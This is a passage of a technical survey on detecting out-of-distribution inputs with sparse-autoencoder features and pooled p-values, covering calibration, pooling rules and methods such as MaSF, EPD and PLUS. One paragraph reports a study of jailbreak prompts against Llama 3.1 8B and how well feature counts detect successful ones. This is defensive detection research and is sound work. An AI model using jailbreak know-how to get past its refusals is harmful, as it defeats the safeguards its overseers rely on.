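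With CIFAR-10 as normal data, NAC's FPR95 averaged 18.3% over four far-OOD datasets, compared with 24.3% for the best of twelve older methods in the same table. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 40.1% and 50.7%. If FPR95 has its usual meaning here, NAC detected about 82% of the OOD inputs with CIFAR-10 and 60% with CIFAR-100 at a 5% false-positive rate. On photographs of places, with CIFAR-100 as normal data, NAC's FPR95 was 73.6%, worse than that of nine of the twelve older methods.

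These results do not isolate the effect of the histogram. NAC computes a neuron's "state" by multiplying its output by a gradient, which reflects how much the neuron influences the prediction, and then squeezing the result to between 0 and 1. A detector that applied the same histograms to pre-activations could do better or worse.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) adapts these records to neural networks used in radio receivers. It describes each unit by a density curve sampled at ten points, whereas an earlier method kept only the unit's mean.

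In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) extended NAC to networks that predict numbers instead of classes. On six of ten datasets, NAC's score correlated better with OOD status than two standard uncertainty methods did. The test was easy because the team made the OOD inputs by shifting normal data by about four standard deviations and tuned NAC's settings on OOD inputs generated for tuning.

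SAE detectors do not yet calibrate features in this much detail. Karmacharya and colleagues store one mean per feature and class, with no measure of spread.

### Which features to keep

A feature "fires" when its value is nonzero after thresholding. How often it fires helps in deciding whether to include it in the detector, even if the detector scores pre-activations.

Dead features are the easiest to drop, since most of their pre-activations are random mixtures of the dense activations. Their number depends on the model. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, but on many protein and vision models most features were dead even in the best configuration. In the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

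Dense features are at the other extreme. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define them as features active on more than 10% of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). They respond to such a wide range of text that seeing one active is little help in telling whether an input is OOD.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are a by-product of SAE training. They removed the dense features' directions from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect, so dense features seem to reflect something in the model itself.

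The team then identified what some of them track:

- the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or context
- the current topic of the text
- how uncertain the model is about the next token
- the first letter of the next token
- whether a token is a content word, such as a noun or verb
- the direction in which the dense activations vary most

More than half of the dense features remained unexplained.

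Some of these signals would mislead a detector. If the calibration texts are long and a new input is short, position features may have unusual average values even if the input is otherwise normal. Features that track the model's uncertainty might help, since an unfamiliar input could change that uncertainty. Firing frequency alone cannot distinguish misleading features from helpful ones, so removing all dense features may discard useful ones. Sun and colleagues did not test OOD detection.

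Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions, and this pairing was strong for most features active on more than 30% of tokens. When one feature's pre-activation rises, the other's falls by a similar amount relative to its spread. Testing both tails of each feature therefore counts the same evidence twice, while testing only the upper tail of each covers both directions once.

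Calibration data can easily miss rare features. A feature that fires on one normal input in 100,000 has a 90% chance of never firing among 10,000 calibration inputs, which makes it look dead. If an SAE has 5,000 such features and they fire independently, about 5% of normal inputs will activate at least one of them. A detector that raises an alarm whenever a feature unseen in calibration fires would flag most of those inputs. The SAE's training data are usually far more plentiful, so they give a better estimate of how often rare features fire. Pre-activations also help, because even a feature that never fires has 10,000 calibration values, although none of them shows how high it goes when it fires.

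### 16,384 features and 10,000 inputs

Filtering still leaves thousands of features, and with that many, some will look extreme on almost any input. Take an SAE with *m* = 16,384 features and *n* = 10,000 calibration inputs. For one feature, a fresh normal input adds one more value to the 10,000 already recorded. If all 10,001 come from the same distribution and there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the largest. The fresh input therefore exceeds the calibration maximum with probability 1/10,001. The expected number of features on which this happens is

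*m*/(*n* + 1) = 16,384/10,001 ≈ 1.6.

An alarm that sounds when any feature exceeds its calibration maximum is silent on all 10,000 calibration inputs, because those inputs set the maxima. On fresh normal inputs, if the features are independent, its FPR is

1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))ᵐ ≈ 81%.

Checking the minimum as well raises this to 96%. The early monitors' false alarms on validation images are a milder case of the same problem.

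A detector that flags inputs by their smallest p-value runs into the same limit. For a 1% FPR over 16,384 independent features, each feature's p-value needs a cutoff of about 0.0000006. The lowest p-value that 10,000 inputs can produce is about 0.0001, more than 160 times too high. Only a larger calibration set lowers that floor:

| Calibration inputs | Expected features above their maximum | Fresh normal inputs flagged |
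|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 1,630,000 | 0.010 | 1.0% |

Real features are not independent, since all of them are computed from the same dense activations. The expected number of exceedances per input stays at 1.6, but they tend to fall on fewer inputs, so the alarm would probably flag less than 81% of normal inputs. The average FPR cannot exceed *m*/(*n* + 1) however the features are correlated, so about 1.64 million calibration inputs are enough to keep it at or below 1%. Fewer may be enough if the features are strongly correlated, but finding out how many requires testing on fresh normal data.

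A z-score has no such floor, but the right cutoff depends on the shape of each feature's distribution. If every feature were Gaussian, a cutoff of 4.85 standard deviations would give the required false-positive rate of 0.0000006 per feature, and 10,000 inputs are plenty for estimating a mean and a standard deviation. But 10,000 inputs are too few to confirm that a feature is Gaussian that far into the tail, and heavy-tailed features would exceed the cutoff too often. The 2023 tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance. It would put the cutoff at about 1,277 standard deviations, and a detector with that cutoff would hardly ever flag anything.

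A more practical remedy is to combine evidence from several features. With 10,000 calibration inputs and independent features, an alarm that requires at least six features to exceed their calibration maxima would flag about 0.7% of fresh normal inputs. We cannot estimate this rate from the same calibration data, because no calibration input exceeds any feature's maximum. Another way to pool the evidence is to combine the features' p-values.

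### Why three data splits

The detector therefore needs separate normal data for three jobs: training the SAE, fitting the feature statistics and setting the final threshold.

The last separation matters most because the FPR depends on it. The threshold must be set on inputs that the rest of the detector processes exactly as it will process new ones. Inputs used to set the features' ranges don't qualify, because they can never fall outside those ranges. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, for example, sets its threshold on a held-out set of clean images.

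Setting the threshold on the same data used to fit the score does less harm when the score is simple. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) compares a new method with detectors fitted only to anomaly-free reference data. Those detectors took their thresholds from the same reference data, and their measured FPR still matched the intended 5%. The new method is also fitted to the data under inspection, so it needed held-out data to avoid a biased threshold. A detector built on the extremes of 16,384 features can fit its calibration data far more closely than a mean and a standard deviation can.

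Keeping the feature statistics separate from the SAE's training data matters less. Haroush and colleagues computed their channel statistics on the classifier's training images and used separate validation images only for the final p-value. They prove that this keeps the FPR at the chosen level, because flaws in the statistics affect the validation images and new inputs in the same way. The flaws can still reduce recall. If an SAE's features behave differently on its training data than on fresh normal data, every fresh input looks slightly unusual, the threshold rises to compensate, and mildly unusual OOD inputs fall below it. For their main benchmark, Haroush and colleagues gave up the guarantee and calibrated everything on training images. Detection hardly changed when they repeated the test with held-out data.

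The FPR can drift considerably on later normal data. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined detectors whose thresholds were set at the same quantile of reference data from normally operating machines. On held-out normal records, the FPR ranged from 0.05% to 16.58% with one image encoder and from 2.05% to 4.57% with another.

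## Pooling thousands of feature scores into one

Calibration gives every feature its own anomaly score, and a pooling rule combines an input's thousands of scores into one. The examples below use 16,384 features, which is small for a current SAE. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) studied SAEs with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

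An OOD input might change one feature a lot or thousands of features slightly, and a rule that catches one kind of change can miss the other. Haroush and colleagues cite a 1954 result by the statistician Allan Birnbaum to make the general point that nobody can design a test that beats all others without knowing the OOD distribution.

### Six pooling rules

Let *a*ᵢ be the anomaly score of feature *i*, such as its z-score, and *p*ᵢ its p-value. There are *m* features, and *p*₍₁₎, *p*₍₂₎, … are the p-values sorted from smallest to largest.

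- **Maximum:** the largest *a*ᵢ. It responds to one extreme feature and ignores the rest.
- **Sum:** *a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ. It responds to a small shift that many features share. The mean is the sum divided by *m*, so it flags the same inputs.
- **Mean of the top few:** the average of the *k* largest scores. It responds when a handful of features are high together.
- **Count above a cut-off:** the number of features with *a*ᵢ ≥ *c*. It responds when unusually many features are moderately high, but a feature far above *c* counts no more than one just above it.
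- **Fisher's statistic:** −2(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₘ). It adds up evidence from every feature, and the logarithm gives very small p-values extra weight.
- **Simes' statistic:** the smallest of *m* *p*₍ᵢ₎/*i*. It multiplies the smallest p-value by *m*, the next by *m*/2, the next by *m*/3 and so on, then takes the lowest result. One tiny p-value can make it low, and so can several fairly small ones.

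A high value is anomalous for all of these statistics except Simes', for which a low value is. If the p-values are independent and uniform on normal data, Simes' statistic is also uniform between 0 and 1, so flagging values of 0.01 or less gives a 1% FPR. Under the same conditions, Fisher's statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom.

With only five features, the 1% threshold for Fisher's statistic is 23.2. Two invented inputs show how the rules differ:

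| p-values | Fisher | Simes | Flagged at a 1% FPR by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 18.8 | 0.005 | Simes |
| 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 24.1 | 0.09 | Fisher |

Simes' statistic catches the input with one very unusual feature, and Fisher's catches the one whose features are all slightly unusual.

### One large shift or many small ones

Suppose 16,384 independent features have z-scores that are exactly Gaussian on normal data, and only high values count as anomalous. Each rule has a 1% FPR.

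This requires a threshold of about 4.85 standard deviations for the maximum, as calculated earlier. Suppose an OOD input shifts one feature by 6 standard deviations. That feature exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(6 − 4.85), or about 87%. The other features occasionally exceed it by chance, which brings recall to 88%.

The sum of 16,384 independent z-scores has a standard deviation of √16,384 = 128, so its threshold is 2.33 × 128, or about 298. The same shift raises the sum by only 6, less than a twentieth of its standard deviation, so recall is 1.1%, barely above the FPR.

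If every feature shifts by 0.1 instead, the sum rises by 1,638, or 12.8 of its standard deviations, and recall is close to 100%. The maximum hardly changes, because each feature's chance of exceeding 4.85 rises only from about 0.0000006 to 0.000001. Recall using the maximum is therefore about 2%.

The table adds two cases between these extremes. The count flags inputs with at least 35 features scoring above 3. Because the count is always a whole number, its FPR is 0.7% instead of exactly 1%. The top-ten figures are approximate.

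| Features that shift | Size of shift | Maximum | Simes | Mean of top ten | Count above 3 | Fisher | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 88% | 88% | 45% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 3 | 81% | 84% | over 99% | 99% | 51% | 12% |
| 200 | 2 | 36% | 38% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | 79% |
| all 16,384 | 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 23% | near 100% | near 100% |

Simes' statistic behaves much like the maximum throughout. Without one extreme feature, it reaches 0.01 only when the number of p-values below some level is about 100 times what chance would produce, and moderate shifts rarely achieve that. Fisher's statistic behaves more like the sum but does much better than the sum when a few hundred features shift by 2 or 3 standard deviations.

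The top-ten mean and the count do best in the middle rows, but each has a setting to choose, *k* for the mean and *c* for the count. Averaging the top ten suits an anomaly that affects dozens of features but dilutes one that affects a single feature. An operator who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't pick the best *k* or *c* in advance.

The direction of the shifts matters too. If half the features rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, the changes cancel and the sum's recall drops from near 100% to 1%. Summing squared z-scores prevents the cancellation but raises recall only to about 8%, because squaring discards the direction of each shift, which makes small shifts much harder to tell from noise.

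A larger dictionary makes detection harder unless the added features also respond to the OOD input. With 1,048,576 features, the threshold for the maximum is 5.62, and the maximum's recall when one feature shifts by 6 falls from 88% to 65%. When 50 features each shift by 3, the sum's recall falls from 12% to about 1.5%.

These figures also assume exact p-values. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so Simes' statistic falls to 0.01 only if at least 164 features share that value. Each feature can add at most 18.4 to Fisher's statistic, whereas an exact p-value at 6 standard deviations would add 41.5.

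### Correlated features

Real features are correlated, and even weak correlation can ruin a textbook threshold. Let ρ be the correlation between every pair of z-scores. The variance of their sum is then

*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ.

A correlation of ρ = 0.01, too small to notice on a scatter plot, increases the standard deviation of the sum from 128 to 1,643. The threshold of 298 now flags 43% of normal inputs. Raising it to 3,823 brings the FPR back to 1%, but the recall for a shift of 0.1 in every feature drops from near 100% to about 9%, because the normal data now vary in almost the same way as the anomaly.

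The maximum is safer in this respect, because correlation cannot raise its FPR above about 1% here.

An SAE's pre-activations are far from independent. Oh and colleagues' SAE, for example, has 7,680 features but only 768 dense activations. If the dense activations were independent Gaussians and the feature directions were spread as evenly as possible, the sum of the squared z-scores would be ten times a sum of 768 independent squares. A threshold calculated to flag 1% of normal inputs, assuming 7,680 independent features, would then flag about 23% of them.

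A detector can whiten the pre-activations, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, but the sum of their squares is again the Mahalanobis distance.

The other remedy is to calibrate the pooled score itself by comparing it with the pooled scores of held-out normal inputs. These inputs have the same correlations as later normal inputs, so this method doesn't require a model of the correlations. It corrects the FPR but cannot restore the recall lost to correlation.

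### From channel p-values to a whole network

Haroush and colleagues combined all these steps in a detector for image classifiers in 2021. It has no SAE and works on the classifier's channels. For each image, it does the following:

1. It takes the largest value of each channel across all positions in the image.
2. It converts this value into a two-sided p-value by comparing it with the values from training images of the predicted class.
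3. It combines the p-values in each layer with Simes' statistic.
4. It combines the layers with Fisher's statistic.
5. It compares the result with the same statistic on normal images, which gives a final p-value.

The team calls the detector MaSF, for Max-Simes-Fisher. It reads the outputs of the convolution and dense layers, which are linear, so its inputs resemble pre-activations more than thresholded features. Combining the channels within each layer before combining layers prevents a layer with many channels from dominating. The last step replaces the chi-squared threshold, which would be wrong because the layers are correlated. (The paper's pseudocode takes a maximum in the Simes step, where the statistic needs a minimum.)

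Using the predicted class creates a complication, since a normal image that the classifier mislabels may look unusual for the wrong class. If α is the chosen significance level, Haroush and colleagues prove that the FPR is at most

α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy).

For a classifier with 95% accuracy and α = 1%, the FPR bound is 5.95%. A stricter version computes a p-value for every class and keeps the largest. It flags an image only if the image is unusual for all classes, which keeps the FPR at or below α.

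They tested MaSF with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet-34, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The OOD images came from other datasets, for 18 combinations in total. At a 5% FPR, the average recall was:

| Detector | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 46.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.1% |
| ResFlow | 89.6% |
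| Gram | 94.9% |
| MaSF | 96.4% |

ResFlow replaces the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian with a learned distribution. Gram measures how far products of channel values fall outside their range on training data. Gram did slightly better than MaSF in several of the DenseNet tests, but computing its statistics took about 32 times as long as a prediction from a small classifier, while computing MaSF's took about as long as the prediction.

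To see why Gram worked, the team rebuilt parts of it within their own framework. Summing the channels' raw Gram values gave an average recall of 54.6%, while summing how far each value lay outside its channel's usual range gave 89.3%. This supports calibrating each channel before pooling, at least when the scores are summed.

They also compared pooling rules directly, using the same 18 combinations:

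| Rule for channels | Rule for layers | Recall with maximum over positions | Recall with mean over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

Fisher's statistic worked better for combining layers, which suggests that an anomaly usually affects many of them. MaSF had an average recall of only 64.7% when it used its best single layer.

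Haroush and colleagues suggest two reasons why Simes' statistic did better on channels. The anomaly may affect only a few channels, or the channels may be so correlated that Fisher's statistic becomes too noisy. Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. When they kept a random 5% of the channels in each layer, average recall fell only from 96.4% to 94.5%. If the anomaly had affected only a few channels, discarding 95% of all channels at random would usually have removed the evidence.

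Correlation between layers also increased the variance of Fisher's statistic. In DenseNet, even distant layers were correlated, and the team suspects this is why MaSF did less well there. They tried grouping weakly correlated layers, applying Fisher's statistic within each group and Simes' across groups, but recall improved only marginally.

MaSF was much weaker on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, or the reverse, a version that gave 5% of the weight to the classifier's final layer averaged 17.3% recall, compared with 27.6% for the classifier's own confidence. Raising the final layer's weight to 25% increased MaSF's near-OOD recall to 23.2% but lowered its average on the main benchmark from 96.7% to 94.2%. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which near-OOD images share with the normal data, so including them adds noise.

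At a weight of 50%, recall fell to zero in every test that used ResNet-34 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. There were only 500 calibration images per class for 100 final-layer channels, so both normal and OOD images received the lowest possible p-value from that layer.

These results are encouraging for pooling p-values, but they don't show which rule works best for an SAE. The two best rules for channels differed by only 1.1 percentage points, and an SAE layer can have many more features than a classifier layer has channels.

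### Pooling without assuming independence

Another way to deal with correlation is to use a rule that remains valid under any dependence. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) averages the p-values from different layers and doubles the result. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proved that twice the mean of any set of valid p-values is also a valid p-value, however the originals are correlated.

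At each layer, the detector finds the validation images whose dense activations are closest to the new image's. It then tests whether the neighbours from one class are significantly closer than those from the others. After correcting for the number of tests, it averages the p-values across layers and classes. It accepts the image if the smallest resulting p-value is significant and the image lies close enough to the predicted class's validation data.

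A small p-value therefore means "accept" in p-DkNN but "flag" in MaSF. The significance level in p-DkNN limits how often the detector accepts an image without good evidence for one class, but does not fix the share of normal images it flags. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a strict version rejected 10% of the normal images, although the classifier labelled about 99% of them correctly. The team had to relax the procedure and give deeper layers more weight.

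In their main comparison, they adjusted the detectors to accept about the same share of normal images. The baseline was a threshold on the network's own confidence. Each range covers two OOD datasets:

| Normal data | FPR of p-DkNN | Recall of p-DkNN | Recall of the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 4.4% | 82–83% | 80–93% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 9.2% | 60–84% | 23–25% |
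| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.0% | 63–64% | 46–48% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 11.2% | 71–73% | 79–83% |

p-DkNN was far better on clothing and clearly better on house numbers, but worse on traffic signs and on one of the two digit tests. These experiments do not isolate the averaging rule, because the detectors also differ in what they measure.

The averaging rule would be a poor choice for thousands of SAE features. Suppose nine layers give p-values of 0.001 and a tenth gives 0.1. Twice their mean is 0.022, which is not significant at the 1% level, even though nine of the ten p-values are far below 0.01. The problem is worse with many features. P-values average 0.5 on normal data, and the mean must drop to 0.005 for the rule to reach the 1% level. If each of the 16,384 Gaussian features shifts by 0.1, their p-values still average about 0.47. If the features were independent, the sum would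 catch nearly every such input, while the averaging rule would catch none.

ReBeL, a 2020 method by Raghuram and colleagues, also tests each layer's nearest neighbours and combines the p-values, but it treats the layers as independent. Haroush and colleagues object that its final output is therefore not a valid p-value. In detection tests by Dziedzic and colleagues, ReBeL performed about as well as p-DkNN on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. An invalid p-value can still rank inputs well, and calibrating it on held-out normal data would correct its FPR.

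### Counting active features

With an SAE, the simplest pooled score is the number of active features. *At the Edge of Understanding*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests the idea that unfamiliar text activates more features than ordinary text. All its scores use features after ReLU.

The team used a small language model trained only on simple children's stories without typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. They added typos to stories the model had not seen and counted the distinct features active anywhere in each story. The count rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. Stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than the clean stories.

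The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more varied text. On one set of exam questions, misspelling 75% of the words increased the number of active features by about 10%.

A raw count treats common and rare features alike. The paper's main detector, the energy score, gives rare features more weight and also includes the SAE's reconstruction error:

*E* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/*s* + Σ *f*ᵢ ln((1 − *r*ᵢ)/*r*ᵢ)

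Here *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of the dense activations *x*, *s* is the median reconstruction error on training data, *f*ᵢ is the feature's activation after ReLU, and *r*ᵢ is the share of training examples on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 0.01% has a weight of 9.2. A feature active on more than half the examples has a negative weight, so it lowers the score.

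For the small model, the team set thresholds by the mean and standard deviation of the energy score on normal stories. On stories with typos in 80% of the words, they found:

| Threshold | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| Mean + 2.5 standard deviations | 0.9% | 98.2% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 88.6% |

These are strong results at low FPRs, but the task was easy. When only 20% of the words had typos, the energy score's AUROC fell from 99.9% to 81.5%. On the same task, the Mahalanobis distance reached 76.2% and the entropy of the model's predictions reached 57.3%. These comparisons tested only the combined score, so the energy score's advantage may come from the features, the reconstruction error or both.

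The paper also studies jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The team tried 9,938 such prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,571 succeeded. They selected the 100 features most correlated with success. On average, successful prompts activated 10.2 of these features and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because the team chose the features for that correlation, but successful prompts also activated more features overall.

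This comparison covers only successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, with no ordinary prompts, so it cannot show that jailbreaks activate more features than normal data does. A detector based on the number of additional active features identified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks but also flagged 32% of the unsuccessful ones. That FPR is far too high for rare inputs.

Counting active features on a single token cannot detect OOD inputs if the SAE uses TopK. With *k* = 64, exactly 64 features are active on every token that has at least 64 positive pre-activations, whether the text is normal or OOD, so any threshold on the count would flag either nearly every token or none. The ICML paper therefore uses only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages large total activation but lets the number of active features vary.

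Even with TopK, the number of *distinct* features active over a whole text can vary. A hundred tokens with 64 active features each could activate as few as 64 distinct features, if every token activates the same ones, or as many as 6,400, if no two tokens share any. Typos might increase this number by making the active features vary more between tokens, but the paper did not test TopK SAEs.

Pre-activations avoid the restriction. Before TopK removes any features, a detector can count those whose pre-activations exceed their own 99.9th percentile on normal data. A normal input would have about 16 such features out of 16,384 on average, and an OOD input can have more.

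## Comparing a feature pattern with that of the predicted class

A single record of each feature's normal values is too coarse for a classifier with many classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. Suppose one feature responds to huskies. Its pre-activations average 5 on husky images and 0 on images of the other 999 classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Over all normal data, its mean is then 0.005 and its standard deviation 1.01. If the classifier labels a new image "husky" but the feature's value is only 1, that value is unusually low for a husky image, at four standard deviations below the husky mean. But it is ordinary for normal data as a whole, at about one standard deviation above the overall mean. The overall record cannot show that an expected feature is missing, because 99.9% of normal images lack it too.

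A class-conditional profile stores each feature's usual values separately for every class, and the detector compares an input with the profile of the class the model predicts. MaSF and some of the early range monitors did this for ordinary neurons and channels, and Karmacharya and colleagues' SAE detector also stores class means. Energy Profile Divergence scores feature values after thresholding, while PLUS uses thresholded values only to choose directions in the dense activations.

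### How Energy Profile Divergence works

Oh and colleagues designed Energy Profile Divergence (EPD) for vision transformers. It reads the 768 dense activations of a token that the transformer adds to summarise the whole image. ("Energy" here just means feature activation, and EPD has nothing to do with the energy score for misspelled text.) It works as follows:

1. A TopK SAE, trained on ImageNet's training images, turns each image into 7,680 features, at most 128 of them non-zero.
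2. For each class, the detector averages the feature values of the class's training images. This gives one mean per feature.
3. It keeps the *L* features with the highest means. *L* is 15% of the dictionary, or 1,152 features.
4. For a new image, it looks up the predicted class and takes the image's values on that class's *L* features. It divides them by their sum, which turns them into shares *P*ᵢ. The class means, divided by their own sum, give the shares *Q*ᵢ.
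5. The anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

EPD = Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ)

The score is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. Features with *P*ᵢ = 0 add nothing to the sum. If all *L* values are zero, the shares are undefined, and an implementation needs a separate rule.

Take an invented class with only four features, whose means are 5, 3, 1 and 1:

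| | Feature values | Shares | EPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | |
| Normal image | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | 0.11 |
| OOD image, weak and even | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.24 |
| OOD image, weak but in proportion | 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 0 |

For the weak and even image, the sum is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.3) + 2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = −0.17 − 0.05 + 0.46 = 0.24. A threshold of 0.2 would flag this image and accept the normal one. It would also accept the last image, whose values are all a fifth of the class mean, because dividing the values by their total removes the overall strength.

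The score splits into two parts. Let *q* be the share of the class profile that falls on features active in the image, and *Q*′ the class's shares rescaled to add up to 1 over those features. Then

EPD = ln(1/*q*) + Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*Q*′ᵢ).

The first part measures how much of the profile belongs to features that are inactive for the image, and the second measures how the proportions of the active features differ from those in the profile. For the normal image above, *q* is 0.9, and the first part accounts for 0.105 of the 0.109. In the real detector, an image has at most 128 active features, so at least 1,024 of the class's 1,152 are zero. Every normal image therefore scores above zero, and the threshold must allow for that.

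### What OOD images do to the profile

A classifier must assign every OOD image to one of its classes. Oh and colleagues found that, averaged over all classes, OOD images activated the features of their predicted class far more than those of other classes, but less than real members of the class did. For example, nature photographs from iNaturalist that the classifier labelled "plant pot" strongly activated the features typical of plant pots but hardly activated those typical of rosehips.

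OOD images also activated the class's features more evenly. When the team sorted these features by their mean activation on normal data, normal images had a few high values followed by a steep drop, while OOD images had a lower peak and a flatter curve.

Part of this flattening comes from ranking the features by one group's averages, which makes that group's curve fall steeply and almost any other group's curve look flatter. The OOD curves also average over many images, so they could be flat even if each image has a sharp pattern of its own. Detection results on single images are better evidence than these averaged curves.

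EPD discards the overall strength of the activations, so it uses how evenly they are spread but not how weak they are. In a test of different ways to compare an image with the class profile, EPD had an average FPR95 of 40.96%, Euclidean distance 44.83% and cosine similarity 57.45%. Cosine similarity also ignores overall strength, so discarding strength does not explain EPD's advantage.

### EPD's results on OpenOOD v1.5

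The benchmark pairs ImageNet with five OOD datasets. The two near-OOD datasets are SSB-Hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The table compares EPD with three detectors that use Mahalanobis distances on the dense activations of the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. MDS++ measures the distance to class means after rescaling each activation vector to length 1. RMDS uses a relative version of the distance, and RMDS++ adds the rescaling.

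| Dataset | EPD FPR95 | RMDS FPR95 | RMDS++ FPR95 | MDS++ FPR95 | EPD AUROC | MDS++ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 82.41% | 84.53% | 83.29% | 83.97% | 72.21% | 74.04% |
| NINCO (near) | 48.06% | 46.22% | 43.86% | 44.90% | 85.74% | 88.55% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 17.84% | 19.46% | 13.34% | 11.97% | 95.17% | 97.18% |
| Textures (far) | 30.44% | 37.23% | 34.74% | 31.37% | 91.06% | 90.57% |
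| OpenImage-O (far) | 26.03% | 29.57% | 26.45% | 25.21% | 92.12% | 93.11% |
| **Average** | 40.96% | 43.40% | 40.34% | 39.48% | 87.26% | 88.69% |

In Oh and colleagues' main comparison, EPD has the best average FPR95 and RMDS the second best. MDS++ and RMDS++ appear only in the supplement, where both have a lower (better) average than EPD. But the order varies with the implementation. A later run by two of the same authors, on the same kind of classifier, puts MDS++ at 41.21% and RMDS++ at about 42.5%, both slightly worse than EPD, so it is fair to treat the three methods as tied.

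The choice of settings also favours EPD. The team tried twelve combinations of dictionary size and *k* and selected the one with the lowest overall FPR95, 40.96%, which they also report as the main result. They therefore appear to have tuned on the test data, although Zhang and colleagues supply separate OOD images for tuning. The choice of *L* matters little, since varying it from 12% to 20% of the dictionary changed the FPR95 by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

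On DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, EPD's FPR95 averaged 36.1% over the five datasets, but the paper gives no other detector's results for this model. (The paper's figure of 40.50% is the midpoint of the near-OOD and far-OOD averages, unlike its figures for the other two models.) On Swin-T, a transformer that processes images in local windows, EPD averaged 43.59% and RMDS 43.91%. (The main text gives 41.37% for RMDS, which does not match the results by dataset.) With CIFAR-100 as normal data, EPD came fourth of sixteen methods at 45.39%. ViM came first at 40.22%. It combines the classifier's output with the part of the dense activations that lies outside their main directions.

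### How PLUS works

Two of EPD's three authors then took a different approach. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, argue that far-OOD images largely fail to activate the features of their predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them much as normal images do. EPD's recall of about 75% on far-OOD data and 35% on near-OOD data fits that account. Their method, PLUS, adds a near-OOD signal to an existing detector:

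1. It rescales the dense activations to length 1, which gives a vector *x*, and trains a TopK SAE on such vectors. The SAE has 6,144 features, at most 32 of them active per image.
2. For each class, it picks the 16 features with the highest mean values after TopK.
3. It takes their decoder directions, the vectors that the decoder adds together to rebuild the activations, and makes them orthonormal. They then have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, but span the same 16-dimensional subspace.
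4. It projects up to 300 training images of the class onto these directions and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of the 16 coordinates.
5. For a new image, it computes the 16 coordinates *u* in the subspace of the predicted class, and from them the whitened squared distance

*D*² = (*u* − μ)ᵀ (Σ + 0.001*I*)⁻¹ (*u* − μ)

6. It standardises *D*² and the existing detector's score *s*, using their means and standard deviations on correctly classified normal validation images, and adds them:

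final score = standardised *s* + 0.5 × standardised *D*²

Whitening gives a deviation more weight in directions where the class varies little. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 along one direction and 0.05 along another, with no correlation. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 4 in the second. The constant 0.001, which keeps the covariance matrix safely invertible, reduces these to 0.24 and 2.9. The constant matters because the variances of a length-1 vector add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.0013 over 768 dimensions.

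Standardisation puts both scores on the same scale before the weight is applied. If an image's score from the existing detector is 1 standard deviation above the normal mean and its *D*² is 3 standard deviations above, the final score is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Shin and Kim fixed the weight at 0.5 in advance and used it for every detector and model.

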